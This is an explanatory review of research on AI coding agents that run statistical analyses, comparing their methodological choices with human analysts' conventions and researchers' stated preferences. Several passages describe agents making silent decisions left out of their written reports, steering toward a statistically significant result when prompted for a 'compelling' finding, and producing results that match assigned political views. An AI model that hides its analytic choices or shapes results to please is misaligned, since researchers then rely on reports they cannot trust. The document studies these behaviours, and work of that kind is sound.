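# Whether AI analysis agents depart from a field's conventions and a researcher's own preferences, and how to detect it

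## What an analysis agent decides, and what counts as a departure

An analysis agent is an AI system that receives a dataset and a question, writes and runs code, reads the results and reports a conclusion. Most analysis agents are coding agents, which connect a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to a computer where it can open files and run programs. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent carries out the whole analysis instead of just giving a researcher advice or code to try, as a chatbot does, so it has to make decisions about method, such as whom to include in the sample and which statistical model to fit. Its choices may differ from those of most researchers in the field, or from what the researcher in charge wanted.

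Researchers in some disciplines already delegate much of this work. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 20% used coding agents more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% or less in public health, education and communication. These figures are rough. Respondents had answered an invitation to a study offering access to Anthropic's own tools, which probably pushes the share up, while the question left out people who use agents only through desktop apps, which pushes it down. Doctoral students and postdocs used agents at more than twice the rate of tenured professors, so the people who delegate most have often had the least time to learn their field's habits.

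### From prompt to report

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, describe how a researcher usually works with an agent. The researcher puts the data files in a folder, starts the agent and types a prompt with the question and some description of the design. The prompt may name an exact estimator or contain little more than "find me something interesting". The agent then inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and chooses an estimate to report.

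The three economists also looked at the order in which agents do these things. They gave the model GPT-6-Luna the data from Card and Krueger's (1994) well-known study of fast-food restaurants and ran it about 3,000 times on random subsets of the restaurants. In 94% of the runs, the agent inspected the data within the first tenth of its steps. In almost 98%, it ran some analysis before saving any script, and in about 23.5%, it edited the final analysis after starting to write the report. The prompt asked for the "most statistically compelling finding", which encourages this sort of exploration. Still, an agent that works in this order has seen results before it settles on a method.

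The first choices in an analysis are about concepts. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well agents plan scientific analyses, uses the example of whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. An analyst who suspects that a player's physique also affects the referee may want to hold it constant. The analyst must then turn "physique" into a column of numbers, perhaps body mass index calculated from height and weight, and fit a model that includes it. The analyst must also decide which players to keep, how to handle missing values, and how to calculate the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to the next.

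The agent's last decision is the verdict, its statement that the evidence does or does not support the hypothesis. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, required a verdict from each of their agents and told them to count inconclusive evidence as "not supported". An agent needs a decision rule to get from its numerical estimates to a verdict. A common rule is to call a hypothesis supported if the p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed when the true effect is zero, is below 0.05. Ideally the researcher fixes the rule in advance.

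A small trial by Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, shows how much a finding can depend on the rule used to judge it. He gave Claude Code random noise formatted as data on 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. It reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. When he objected that it had made many comparisons, it adjusted for the roughly 25 tests it had run. The p-value rose to 0.475 and the agent withdrew the finding, although the data and the estimate had not changed.

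An agent needs an option to fall back on when its instructions don't specify one, and that option is its default. Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, writes that Claude Code runs whatever model the researcher names and otherwise guesses, "usually correctly". It is less obvious than it seems what makes a guess correct when the researcher hasn't named a model.

### A worked example: did the training raise wages?

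Suppose a government offers a training programme in 20 of 40 towns, and a researcher asks an agent whether the programme raised wages. She has records on 4,000 workers, 100 in each town. She tells the agent to use the logarithm of annual wages, so that the estimate is roughly a percentage change, and not to trim outliers (delete extreme wages). She does not mention standard errors, which nearly everyone in her field clusters by town.

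Clustering standard errors by town accounts for workers in the same town sharing a local economy, which means 100 of them provide less information than 100 unrelated people. If each town has *m* workers, and the correlation between two workers in the same town is ρ, clustering multiplies the standard error of a town-wide programme's effect by about √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.02, the factor is √2.98, or 1.73. If the estimated effect is 0.04, about 4%, and the standard error is 0.015 when the code treats all workers as unrelated, the p-value is about 0.008. Clustering leaves the estimate unchanged but raises the standard error to 0.026 and the p-value to about 0.13, so the effect is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

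A point like this, where more than one defensible choice exists, is a fork, and each available choice is an option. (The image goes back to the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who wrote in 2013 of a "garden of forking paths".) The researcher's data contain at least these forks:

| Fork | Options | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | all workers; ages 25 to 54; only workers with records from before the programme | none |
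| Time of measurement | one year later; two years later | none |
| Scale of wages | logarithms; currency | stated preference: logarithms |
| Outliers | keep; delete the top and bottom 1%; cap at the 1st and 99th percentiles | stated preference: no trimming |
| Missing wages | drop the worker; fill in an estimate | none |
| Control variables | none; age and schooling; those plus occupation; those plus occupation and local unemployment | none |
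| Standard errors | clustered by town; clustered by region | convention: by town |

A specification is one fitted model, with its sample, variables and estimator. An analysis path is the full set of options chosen between the raw data and the reported result, including the cleaning before the model and the decision rule after it. The multiverse is the set of all defensible analysis paths for one dataset and question, with their results. Here the options multiply to 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 576 paths, even with a single decision rule. The researcher's two instructions reduce that to 192 if "no trimming" still permits capping. The field's convention of clustering by town reduces it further, leaving the agent 96 paths that follow both the instructions and the convention.

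### Errors, departures and open choices

A convention is an option that most researchers in a field choose for a given analysis decision, or that the field's written standards require. A stated preference is a methodological choice that the researcher has told the agent to make. A departure is a choice by the agent that differs from a convention or a stated preference, whether or not it is an error.

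If the file records a refusal to answer as 999999 and the agent reads this as a wage, the agent has made a plain error, one that nobody would defend whatever their field or preferences. Plain errors may be getting less common. Bertran and his co-authors had an AI auditor screen 4,946 runs by models from late 2025, and 67% passed, though some of the prompts had encouraged bad practice. In the restaurant runs, an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses methodologically sound. The two figures do not show a trend, because the tasks and reviewers differ, but they suggest that a check for errors alone will pass most of what current agents produce.

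Clustering by region instead of town departs from convention. The choice is defensible because workers commute and a shock in one town reaches the next, but it is also open to criticism because a country with 40 towns may have only eight or ten regions, and the usual formula for standard errors works badly with so few clusters. Deleting the top and bottom 1% of wages departs from the researcher's stated preference, even if half the field does the same. When the agent controls for occupation, it makes a choice that neither the field nor the researcher has settled. She may well have a view that she would have given if asked, but a departure from that view is harder to measure than a departure from an instruction because the view isn't written down.

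The categories sometimes overlap. An agent that treats all 4,000 workers as independent departs from convention and also makes a mistake, because the programme reached whole towns. If the government had chosen individual workers by lottery, the same code would be reasonable. Capping extreme wages follows the literal instruction "no trimming" but perhaps not its intent. When the field and the researcher disagree, the agent must depart from one of them, so it helps to say what each departure is from.

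A departure can also be an improvement. Suppose 300 of the workers had no job in the follow-up year and earned nothing. Zero has no logarithm, so the instruction to use log wages forces a choice the researcher did not foresee, and the easy response is to drop those 300 people. But if the programme helped unemployed people into modestly paid jobs, their low wages count towards the average in the programme towns, while similar people elsewhere are still unemployed and get dropped. This can make the training look harmful. An agent that kept everybody and analysed wages in currency would disobey the researcher but answer her question better. She would still need to know about the change. If the agent makes it in the code without mentioning it in the written report, it has made a silent decision, and she will read the result as an answer to a question she did not ask.

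Something similar happened with the restaurant data. Card and Krueger compared employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with employment in Pennsylvania. In one of their main regressions, they counted managers as employees, used conventional standard errors and found a gain of 2.30 employees per restaurant (p = 0.055). Gunsilius and colleagues report that GPT-6-Luna, using the full data, left out managers, used standard errors that allow the scatter to differ between restaurants, and found a gain of 2.97 (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger had also tried leaving out managers as a check, and many economists today would prefer the agent's standard errors. The agent also used a different sample and one fewer control variable. Each of these choices is easy to defend on its own, but together they bring the p-value below 0.05, in a run whose prompt had asked for a compelling result.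 A reader who saw only the agent's report would have no reason to question any of them.

A single run cannot show whether an agent made such a choice by chance or tends to make it. Drift is departure that is systematic across runs or grows during one run. In the restaurant runs, employment excluding managers seemed to be the agents' default measure, because they chose it 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a more significant result.

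### How far human analysts differ

Judging whether an agent's choice is unusual requires knowing what analysts usually do. The best evidence comes from many-analyst studies, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, nearly three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The spread was not readily explained by the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs or their ratings of the quality of one another's analyses.

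Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes, and the answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Beliefs may matter more here, since Borjas and Breznau (2026) later found that the results correlated strongly with the teams' views on immigration policy. In finance, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams the same data and treated the spread between analysts as a source of uncertainty on top of sampling error. Researchers have since run agents on both the immigration and finance data, so the agents' results can be compared directly with those of the human teams.

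The 29 teams used 21 different sets of controls, so the field hardly has a rule about controls. For most choices, a convention is a distribution of practice. Suppose 90% of researchers cluster by town and 10% do something else. One run that clusters by region is no more notable than one researcher who does. A hundred runs that all cluster by region would be notable. So would a hundred that all cluster by town, though less obviously, because none of them follow the minority practice. Detecting a departure therefore requires comparing the share of runs that make each choice with the share of researchers who make it.

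Even trained analysts disagree about which decisions are justifiable. Gu and colleagues had 11 of them judge one another's decisions. Agreement was 80% for decisions about which concepts to include and 75% for decisions about how to turn them into data. The multiverse of 576 wage analyses would be a different size if another researcher had drawn it up.

### How long findings about agents last

Language models change within months, whereas human practice changes over decades. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and compared the size of the effect in September 2026 with the published one. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the published effect remained. Another 34% had weakened,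 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Most of the findings had faded or failed within 15 months of publication. Published research lags behind these changes. In 1,845 publications that compared language models, the median age of the tested model was 474 days, or nearly 16 months, on the day the work appeared (*When Technology Outruns Science*, 2026).

Age alone does not refute a finding. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that a model's age is no guide to how durable the underlying mechanism is, and that the problem arises when authors word an old measurement as a claim about the present. In Queen and Zou's list, the claims that expired are mostly about failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing citations, while those that lasted are mostly about preferences and judgement. An agent's habit of leaving out managers looks more like a preference, which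 is some reason, though not a strong one, to expect such habits to persist. When Gunsilius and his co-authors repeated an experiment in which agents with assigned political views had produced results to match, the effect appeared again on an older Claude model but not on two newer ones. They designed their own test to estimate an agent's behaviour afresh each time, so that it would not depend on how an earlier model behaved.

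## Comparing agents' choices with those of 164 finance teams

In *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues had 164 finance teams test six hypotheses on 720 million trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large European companies. In *AI "Errors"* (2026), Huang, Menkveld and Yu gave the same task to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and ran it 158 times. They call any systematic difference between the agent's results and the humans' an "AI error", without assuming that the humans were right.

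### How the agent did the task

Each hypothesis was that some feature of the market had not changed over time. A team or agent had to choose a measure of the feature, estimate its average annual percentage change, and test whether it differed from zero. Two features are easy to calculate because the data flag the relevant trades: the share of trading volume that comes from clients (H3) and the fraction of client trades made with market orders, which execute at once at the best available price (H5). The other four require more decisions: market efficiency, or how closely prices follow a random walk (H1); the realized spread, which is roughly what traders pay for using market orders (H2); the realized spread that clients pay (H4); and clients' trading revenue relative to their volume (H6).

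The trading data are confidential, so the researchers could not send them to OpenAI's model. They gave the agent the human teams' instructions, a description of each column and a few sample lines. The agent wrote a Python script, which ran on a local computer. If the script crashed or left out a result, the agent received the error message and revised the code, up to eight times. The agent therefore wrote its analysis having seen only the sample lines, whereas the agents in the restaurant runs nearly always inspected the data first. An analyst who has not looked at the data has little reason to suspect outliers, which matters for some of the results below.

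GPT-5.2 might also have learned the human teams' choices in training, because a version of their study had been online since November 2021. Huang and colleagues gave the agent no web access and told it not to draw on the study. When they gave the model the first halves of several paragraphs from the study, it could not complete them. They accept that this does not rule out exposure. But exposure would most likely have made the agents' choices more like the humans', so it is a poor explanation for a difference between them.

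To recover each run's analysis path, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the finished script in a separate process. They gave it a table of forks and options from the human study. At each fork, it had to pick the option that the code implemented, or the closest one if none matched exactly, cite lines of code as evidence, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The agent that wrote the code never saw the table, so the list of options could not influence it. For market efficiency, the table has seven forks, which give 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,440 possible paths. For the client share of volume, there are 288 paths.

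### Two quantities that rank the forks

A fork can help explain why agents and humans get different results only if its options lead to different results and the two groups choose those options at different rates. Huang and colleagues measure each condition separately and multiply the two numbers.

The difference in option shares is

Δ = *w*ₐ − *w*ₕ,

where *w*ₐ is the share of agent runs that take the option and *w*ₕ is the share of human teams that take it. If 60% of agents and 40% of humans take an option, Δ is 0.20.

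The quantile effect, β(τ), is the τ-th quantile of the results on paths that take the option minus the same quantile on paths that do not. The τ-th quantile is the value below which a share τ of the results fall, so β(0.5) is a difference in medians. Means would be uninformative here because a few human estimates are extreme. The average human estimate for clients' realized spread is a fall of 38,276% a year, while the median is a rise of 0.1%.

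The importance of an option at a given quantile is then β(τ) × Δ.

Huang and colleagues checked the method on simulated data where they knew the answer. Their toy case has two forks, each with the options L and R. Results on the four possible paths follow normal distributions with these means:

| Path | Mean result | Humans taking it | Agents taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, then L | 0 | 36% | 16% |
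| L, then R | 2 | 24% | 24% |
| R, then L | 8 | 24% | 24% |
| R, then R | 10 | 16% | 36% |

At both forks, 40% of humans and 60% of agents take R, so Δ is 0.20 at each. The first fork matters more, because switching to R there adds 8 to the mean, while switching at the second adds 2. With 250 simulated results per group, the estimated effects on the median were 8.06 and 2.48, which gives

first fork: 8.06 × 0.20 = 1.61

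second fork: 2.48 × 0.20 = 0.50.

The method ranks the forks correctly, but its estimate of 2.48 is higher than the true effect of 2, only partly by chance. Agents lean towards R at both forks, so when the two groups are pooled, 52% of the paths with R at the second fork also have R at the first, compared with 48% of the paths with L at the second. The second fork's estimate therefore includes a little of the first fork's effect. This bias is small in the toy case but could be large when choices are strongly linked.

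### How the results differ

The table shows the results that agents and humans reported, in percent per year. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the interdecile range is the distance between the 10th and 90th.

| Hypothesis | Median (agents / humans) | Interquartile range (agents / humans) | Interdecile range (agents / humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: market efficiency | −0.2 / −1.1 | 4.2 / 6.7 | 7.5 / 27.3 |
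| H2: realized spread | −0.2 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 7.5 | 25.7 / 28.4 |
| H3: client share of volume | −3.7 / −3.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 3.7 |
| H4: clients' realized spread | −0.8 / 0.1 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 16.2 / 27.1 |
| H5: clients' use of market orders | 0.5 / 0.0 | 4.1 / 0.8 | 120.2 / 2.5 |
| H6: clients' trading revenue | 1.0 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 21.4 | 11.5 / 248.5 |

Huang and colleagues used the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the agents' and humans' results could plausibly come from the same distribution. The results differed significantly for every hypothesis except H2. The agents' results were less spread out than the humans' for five of the six hypotheses when measured by the interdecile range. Their interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the results, was clearly smaller for only three.

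H5 is the main exception. In at least a tenth of the runs, the estimated growth in the fraction of client trades made with market orders was 120% a year or more, which no fraction can sustain for long. This is possibly because the exchange only began flagging market orders in November 2009, years after the data begin. A script that treats missing flags as "not a market order" would produce a sudden jump from zero, which would be an error rather than a difference in convention.

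Huang and colleagues also recomputed every result along the nearest path in the human study's multiverse, which removes differences that the listed forks do not capture. For all six hypotheses, the agents' results now differed significantly from the humans' and had a smaller interquartile range. For H5 the agents' interquartile range fell to zero, so the wide spread in their reported results must come from something outside the listed forks.

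The recomputed medians are close for the two simple hypotheses but further apart for three of the four complex ones. For market efficiency, the agents' median is a rise of 3.5% a year in the chosen measure, while the humans' is a fall of 4.8%. The agents' median is 2.6% for clients' realized spread and 0.1% for clients' trading revenue, compared with 0.5% and −4.4% for the humans. Both groups have the same median for H2, the fourth complex hypothesis.

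### Which choices account for the difference

The largest difference is in the statistical model. Every GPT-5.2 run used a trend regression, which fits a straight line through the measure over time. For market efficiency, only 36% of the human teams did so, while 58% averaged the relative changes from one period to the next and 6% averaged the differences in logarithms. The human teams split almost the same way for the client share of volume.

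Agents also rarely worked with daily data. Market efficiency was calculated daily by 1% of agents and 32% of humans, while 75% of agents calculated it annually. For the client share, 3% of agents and 37% of humans used daily data, while 82% of agents used monthly data.

The remaining difference is that agents did less optional data cleaning than human teams. No agent removed the opening and closing periods of the trading day or treated outliers, and one run in 158 excluded the weeks in which futures contracts expire. Among human teams working on market efficiency, 24% removed the opening and closing periods, 34% treated outliers and 16% excluded those weeks.

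The next table applies the method to market efficiency, using the median. The effects appear to be calculated from results in units of the interquartile range, so the products are useful for ranking forks but not for measuring differences in percentage points per year.

| Option | Humans | Agents | Δ | Effect on median | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative change | 58% | 0% | −0.58 | −2.83 | 1.64 |
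| Trend regression | 36% | 100% | 0.64 | 2.22 | 1.42 |
| Compare daily with monthly returns | 10% | 67% | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Daily data | 32% | 1% | −0.30 | −0.83 | 0.25 |
| No outlier treatment | 66% | 100% | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Keep opening and closing periods | 76% | 100% | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Keep contract-expiry weeks | 84% | 99% | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The positive products mean that each of these differences goes with a higher median for the agents. The first two rows describe the same switch from opposite sides, so adding them would count it twice. The third row concerns a fork that exists only for this hypothesis. The variance ratio, a common measure of efficiency, compares how much prices vary over a longer and a shorter period. Agents mostly compared a month with a day, while humans most often used periods of minutes.

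Most human teams averaged relative changes, so by that standard every GPT-5.2 run departed from convention in its choice of model. The departure in data cleaning shows only across runs, because an agent that leaves outliers alone does what two-thirds of the teams did. If the agents had treated outliers as often as the teams did, about 54 of the 158 runs would have done so, but none did.

Agents' choices were not always more uniform than those of the human teams. For the client share, agents split almost evenly between measuring volume in euros and in contracts, while 70% of human teams used contracts.

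### Other models and the best human teams

Huang and colleagues repeated the market-efficiency analysis with three older OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1) and describe the choices as similar. This is accurate for data cleaning and the use of daily data. Of the 620 runs across all four models, none treated outliers, one removed the opening and closing periods, one excluded expiry weeks and seven used daily data.

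The choice of statistical model is much less stable across AI models. Of the pooled runs, 27% averaged relative changes. None of the 158 GPT-5.2 runs did, so the other three models must have done so in 169 of their 462 runs, or 37%, which is still below the human share of 58%. OpenAI's own models therefore disagree on the choice that matters most for the median, and a researcher who switched models could get a different analysis without changing the prompt.

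An experiment with a different company's models does support the GPT-5.2 result. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents similar hypotheses about trading in a large American index fund. All 150 chose a trend regression and none averaged relative changes. These agents could examine the data, so not seeing the data cannot be the only reason for the choice. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instructions contributed, because asking for an average yearly change, tested against no change, suggests fitting a trend. But Huang and colleagues used much the same wording that the human teams had received, and most of those teams chose other methods, so if the wording matters, it affects agents and people differently.

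Huang and colleagues checked whether the agents look unusual only because many of the human teams were weak. They found eight teams in the top quarter on all three of researchers' credentials, code reproducibility and peer ratings. The recomputed median for market efficiency among these teams was −4.5%, close to the −4.8% of all teams and far from the agents' 3.5%. O’Donovan (2026), who discussed the study at a forum in Singapore in slides also titled *AI “Errors”*, calls this suggestive but points out that eight teams give the comparison little statistical power.

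Results from the same eight teams weaken the claim that agents' results vary less than those of human teams. The eight teams' interquartile range was 2.1 for realized spreads and 3.4 for clients' realized spreads, compared with 9.1 and 6.4 for the agents. So the less careful human teams account for some of the difference in variation between agents and humans.

### What the ranking can support

The ranking is descriptive, and Huang and colleagues state that it does not isolate the causal effect of a fork. The toy case showed how one fork's effect can be attributed to another, and the problem is more serious in the real data because agents tend to make certain choices together. Of the 217 paths that use a trend regression for market efficiency, 158 belong to agents, so the measured effect of a trend regression includes the effects of agents' other common choices. Similarly, every path that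 averages relative changes belongs to a human team, so the measured effect of that method includes the effects of human teams' other common choices.

The multiverse code can compute a result for any path, so a more direct test would be to change only the statistical model in each agent's path and see how far the results move towards the humans'. That would show how much of the gap the statistical model accounts for.

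Huang and colleagues also ranked the options by dropping every path that takes a given option and checking whether the remaining agents and humans still differ. For market efficiency, this method ranks keeping the expiry weeks first, although it comes last in the table above. But dropping those paths leaves 27 human teams and only one agent, so the test was unlikely to find a large difference. The main method handles such lopsided choices better.

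The two groups' paths also come from different kinds of evidence. The human teams filled in a questionnaire after the experiment, choosing the closest option at each fork, while the parser read the agents' choices from code. Menkveld and colleagues asked the teams how well those options described what they had done, and the average ratings ranged from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5 across the hypotheses. These ratings are high, but people may misremember or tidy up their choices. The parser also makes mistakes, especially when no option fits exactly and it has to pick the closest. Mislabelling seems unlikely to explain the gap between a human share of 58% and an agent share of zero, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps. Running the parser on the human teams' code would show how many.

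The ranking applies to the recomputed results, where the agents' and humans' medians for market efficiency are 8.3 percentage points apart. The medians of the results they actually reported are only 0.9 points apart. Menkveld and colleagues had already found that the recomputed estimates poorly predicted what the human teams reported, because the multiverse includes only a few of the decisions behind each result. The ranking is therefore better evidence about which choices differ than about why a particular agent and team reported different numbers.

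The agents' choices may partly reflect how Huang and colleagues used the model. O'Donovan asks whether the problem lies with language models or with the prompt. He notes that the prompt was long, that the agent got no feedback on its method, and that the human teams had to write a paper, which made them justify their choices. He suggests testing a prompt that requires the agent to discuss outliers, expiry weeks and data frequency, and another that asks for several plausible approaches. In the prompt, Huang and colleagues also told the agent to process the files and calculate its measures month by month, which may be one reason so many runs used monthly data for the client share. The results describe GPT-5.2's defaults under this prompt, and a researcher who gives more guidance may well see different choices.

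### Whether human practice is the right yardstick

Menkveld and colleagues wrote in the original study that there "simply is no right path in an absolute sense", so it would be odd to call a different path an error. Huang and colleagues say they take no position on whether the agents' departures are right or wrong. They use humans as the standard on the grounds that the human results reflect accepted practice. But they are not consistently neutral. In their conclusion, they warn that an agent can be "confidently wrong" relative to the human results, while in slides presented in June 2026, they say the agents chose "more robust statistical models".

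The best case for the agents is that their results lack the long tail seen in the human results. A human team might calculate market efficiency every day, average the relative changes from one day to the next and scale the average up to a year. Huang and colleagues argue that this understates the yearly trend, because multiplying average changes together gives less than the average of the changes multiplied together. Human results recomputed this way include falls of more than 100,000% a year, although a positive quantity cannot fall by more than 100%. The agents' results have no such tail because no GPT-5.2 run averaged relative changes. Menkveld (2026) calls this a "benevolent type of AI error" in a post.

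The conclusion is right, although the bias can go either way. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the ratios by which a measure changes over two successive days, then

E(*M*₁*M*₂) = E(*M*₁)E(*M*₂) + Cov(*M*₁, *M*₂).

Averages therefore understate the combined change only when the covariance is positive, meaning that large changes tend to follow large changes. But changes in noisy measures often reverse. If a measure goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though the measure ends where it started. This may be why daily data and relative changes are associated with estimates that are much too high for the client share of volume. A tenth of the human paths for that measure give growth of at least 144% a year, which no market share could sustain. In both cases the agents depart from what most human teams did and so avoid a combination of methods that produces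 nonsensical estimates.

O'Donovan proposes separating "AI errors" from "AI divergences". Errors would be clear mistakes, such as wrong units, faulty code or an estimate of the wrong quantity. Divergences would be defensible choices that differ from the most common human path. This is close to the distinction between plain errors and departures, and it suits the results better than a single label. The implausible growth in H5 is probably an error, and the trend regressions are divergences. But comparison with humans is not enough to sort the cases. O'Donovan points out that without knowing the true trend, nobody can tell whether a gap reflects a failure by the agents, a failure by the humans or a vague question.

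It is also unclear why anyone would want agents to match the human distribution. An agent that did so would choose its method as if at random, averaging relative changes in 58% of its runs and fitting a trend in 36%. A researcher who runs one analysis wants a method that suits her question. The spread of human choices also partly reflects mistakes, so matching it would reproduce the impossible falls of 100,000%.

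Human practice is still a useful reference point because it shows which of an agent's defaults would surprise other people in the field, and so which choices a researcher should check or specify before she relies on the result. It also reveals options that an agent never takes unprompted. A third of the finance teams treated outliers, but no OpenAI model did so on its own in 620 runs. A researcher who would have treated them therefore needs to ask for it. However, the comparison cannot show which estimate is closest to the truth, or which option she would have preferred. O'Donovan suggests that a follow-up study should first fix a true answer for the finance task, then vary the prompts and feedback to see which changes bring the agent closest to it.

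## Do agents narrow or widen the range of methods?

In the finance study, the agents mostly used a narrower set of methods than the human teams. The results appear more mixed in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), which used the immigration data that 73 human teams had already analysed for Breznau and colleagues. Two agents, Claude Code (running Anthropic's Opus 4.7) and Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.5), each tested 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The paper's detailed figures suggest that Codex's methods were less varied than the human teams', that Claude Code's were about as varied, and that both agents favoured some options that human teams rarely chose. Alizadeh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Codex matches the methodological diversity of human teams and that Claude Code substantially exceeds it.

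### The immigration task

The data come from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries whether the government should be responsible for jobs, health care, old-age support, unemployment support, reducing income differences, and housing. A separate file gives each country's immigration stock (the share of residents born abroad) and flow (recent net migration). The agents had to write a research plan of up to 750 words before running any analysis, then carry it out, list every estimated effect and choose a verdict. They could install software and search the web, but were instructed in the prompt not to consult published results. Alizadeh and colleagues compared methods under this neutral prompt, and in separate runs tried prompts that pushed the agents towards a conclusion.

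The human sample consists of 20 teams drawn at random from the 73. The table counts each specification as one estimate, but its percentages weight every team or run equally.

| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 342 | 359 | 1,058 |
| Fewest and most per team or run | 1 and 54 | 2 and 58 | 14 and 107 |
| Significantly negative | 22% | 23% | 19% |
| Not significant | 59% | 61% | 77% |
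| Significantly positive | 19% | 16% | 4% |

Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, but Claude Code's answers did not cover a wider range. Codex's results were distributed much like those of the human teams. The human teams found that immigration significantly raises support for social policy in about a fifth of their specifications, while Claude Code hardly ever found this.

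Alizadeh and colleagues compared the full distributions of estimates using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the shares of two groups' estimates that fall below any given value. Neither agent differed significantly from the humans for jobs, unemployment support and income differences. These results don't show that the distributions were the same, because the distances ranged from 0.17 to 0.28, meaning the shares differed by 17 to 28 percentage points at some effect size. Claude Code's estimates were significantly less spread out than the humans' for housing, health care and a composite of the six questions.

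Claude Code's choices also had little predictable effect on its estimates. Fifteen decisions that Breznau and colleagues identified as influential explain 16% of the variance in Codex's estimates, 4% in the humans' and 0.2% in Claude Code's. An agent can therefore try many methods without learning much about which ones matter.

### Where the choices differ

The next table gives the share of specifications that take each option. The human figures come from the original study's hand-made records. For the agents, Alizadeh and colleagues searched the scripts and output files for text patterns that indicate each option.

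| Option | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 8% | 84% | 60% |
| Logistic regression | 62% | 0% | 18% |
| Multilevel model | 52% | 0% | 8% |
| Separate constants for each country and year | 49% | 36% | 67% |
| Explicitly clustered standard errors | 5% | 86% | 36% |
| Control for GDP per capita | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Composite outcome | 20% | 43% | 23% |
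| At least three Eastern European countries | 28% | 4% | 9% |
| More than 21 countries | 20% | 4% | 9% |

The largest differences are in the type of model. Half of the human specifications are multilevel models, which group respondents by country and let each country's baseline vary around a common average. Codex never used one and Claude Code rarely did. Both relied on ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear regression, and Codex usually clustered the standard errors. Only 5% of the human specifications are coded as clustered, but multilevel models already allow for similarity within countries, and the coding scheme doesn't count that as clustering. The agents and the human teams were therefore partly handling the same problem with different methods.

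The human teams may have preferred logistic regression, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, partly because they began the study by replicating an earlier paper by Brady and Finnigan that used it. They then designed their own analysis. The agents only read about the replication. The teams reduced the survey answers to yes or no in 64% of their specifications, compared with 1% for Claude Code and none for Codex. These 73 teams' preference may not reflect a convention in the whole field.

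Claude Code's plans usually put immigrant stock and flow together in the main specification, so each coefficient describes the effect of one measure with the other held constant. Codex's plans put them in separate specifications, on the grounds that the two are correlated and their effects may be hard to separate in a regression. Alizadeh and colleagues report that none of the 342 human specifications uses stock and flow together as main variables.

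That claim is too strong, because the original coding scheme gives each specification one main immigration variable and so cannot record two. A separate code marks whether the other measure is in the same equation, as it is in 32% of human specifications. Human teams therefore often fitted similar equations but treated one coefficient at a time as the test. The figure for Claude Code is 0%, which contradicts its own plans and suggests that the text search missed its joint specifications.

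The agents' country samples are narrower than the humans' in that both agents rarely included Eastern Europe and never included Hungary, Latvia or Russia. The prompt had told them to focus on "advanced welfare-state democracies", so this looks more like an effect of the prompt than a default. The agents also added some countries that the humans seldom used. Belgium, for example, is in 4% of human specifications, 69% of Codex's and 58% of Claude Code's.

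Alizadeh and colleagues put more weight on the finding that half of Claude Code's runs included at least one specification limited to the 13 rich democracies from Brady and Finnigan's paper, compared with a quarter of human teams. But Claude Code's runs contain about three times as many specifications, so they had more chances to include one. The 13-country sample accounts for 7% of Claude Code's specifications and 16% of the humans'.

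Both agents' estimates differ most from the humans' when the outcome is the composite. Alizadeh and colleagues think the agents built it from a more uniform set of questions, whereas human teams relied on theory to decide which questions belong together. About a quarter of the human specifications, but none of the agents', used a measurement model such as factor analysis, which estimates from the data how well each question reflects an underlying attitude. The prompt allowed "a latent scale", which would have included such a model, but it also required all six questions, which favours a uniform composite.

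The agents' plans include several checks that the human plans never mention. In 90% of its plans, Claude Code proposed leaving out one country at a time to see whether a single country drives the result. Codex proposed this in 25%. Every agent plan compared alternative sources of immigration data. Claude Code also proposed a wild-cluster bootstrap in 45% of its plans and Codex in 5%. This resampling method makes standard errors more trustworthy when there are few clusters, as with 20 or so countries.

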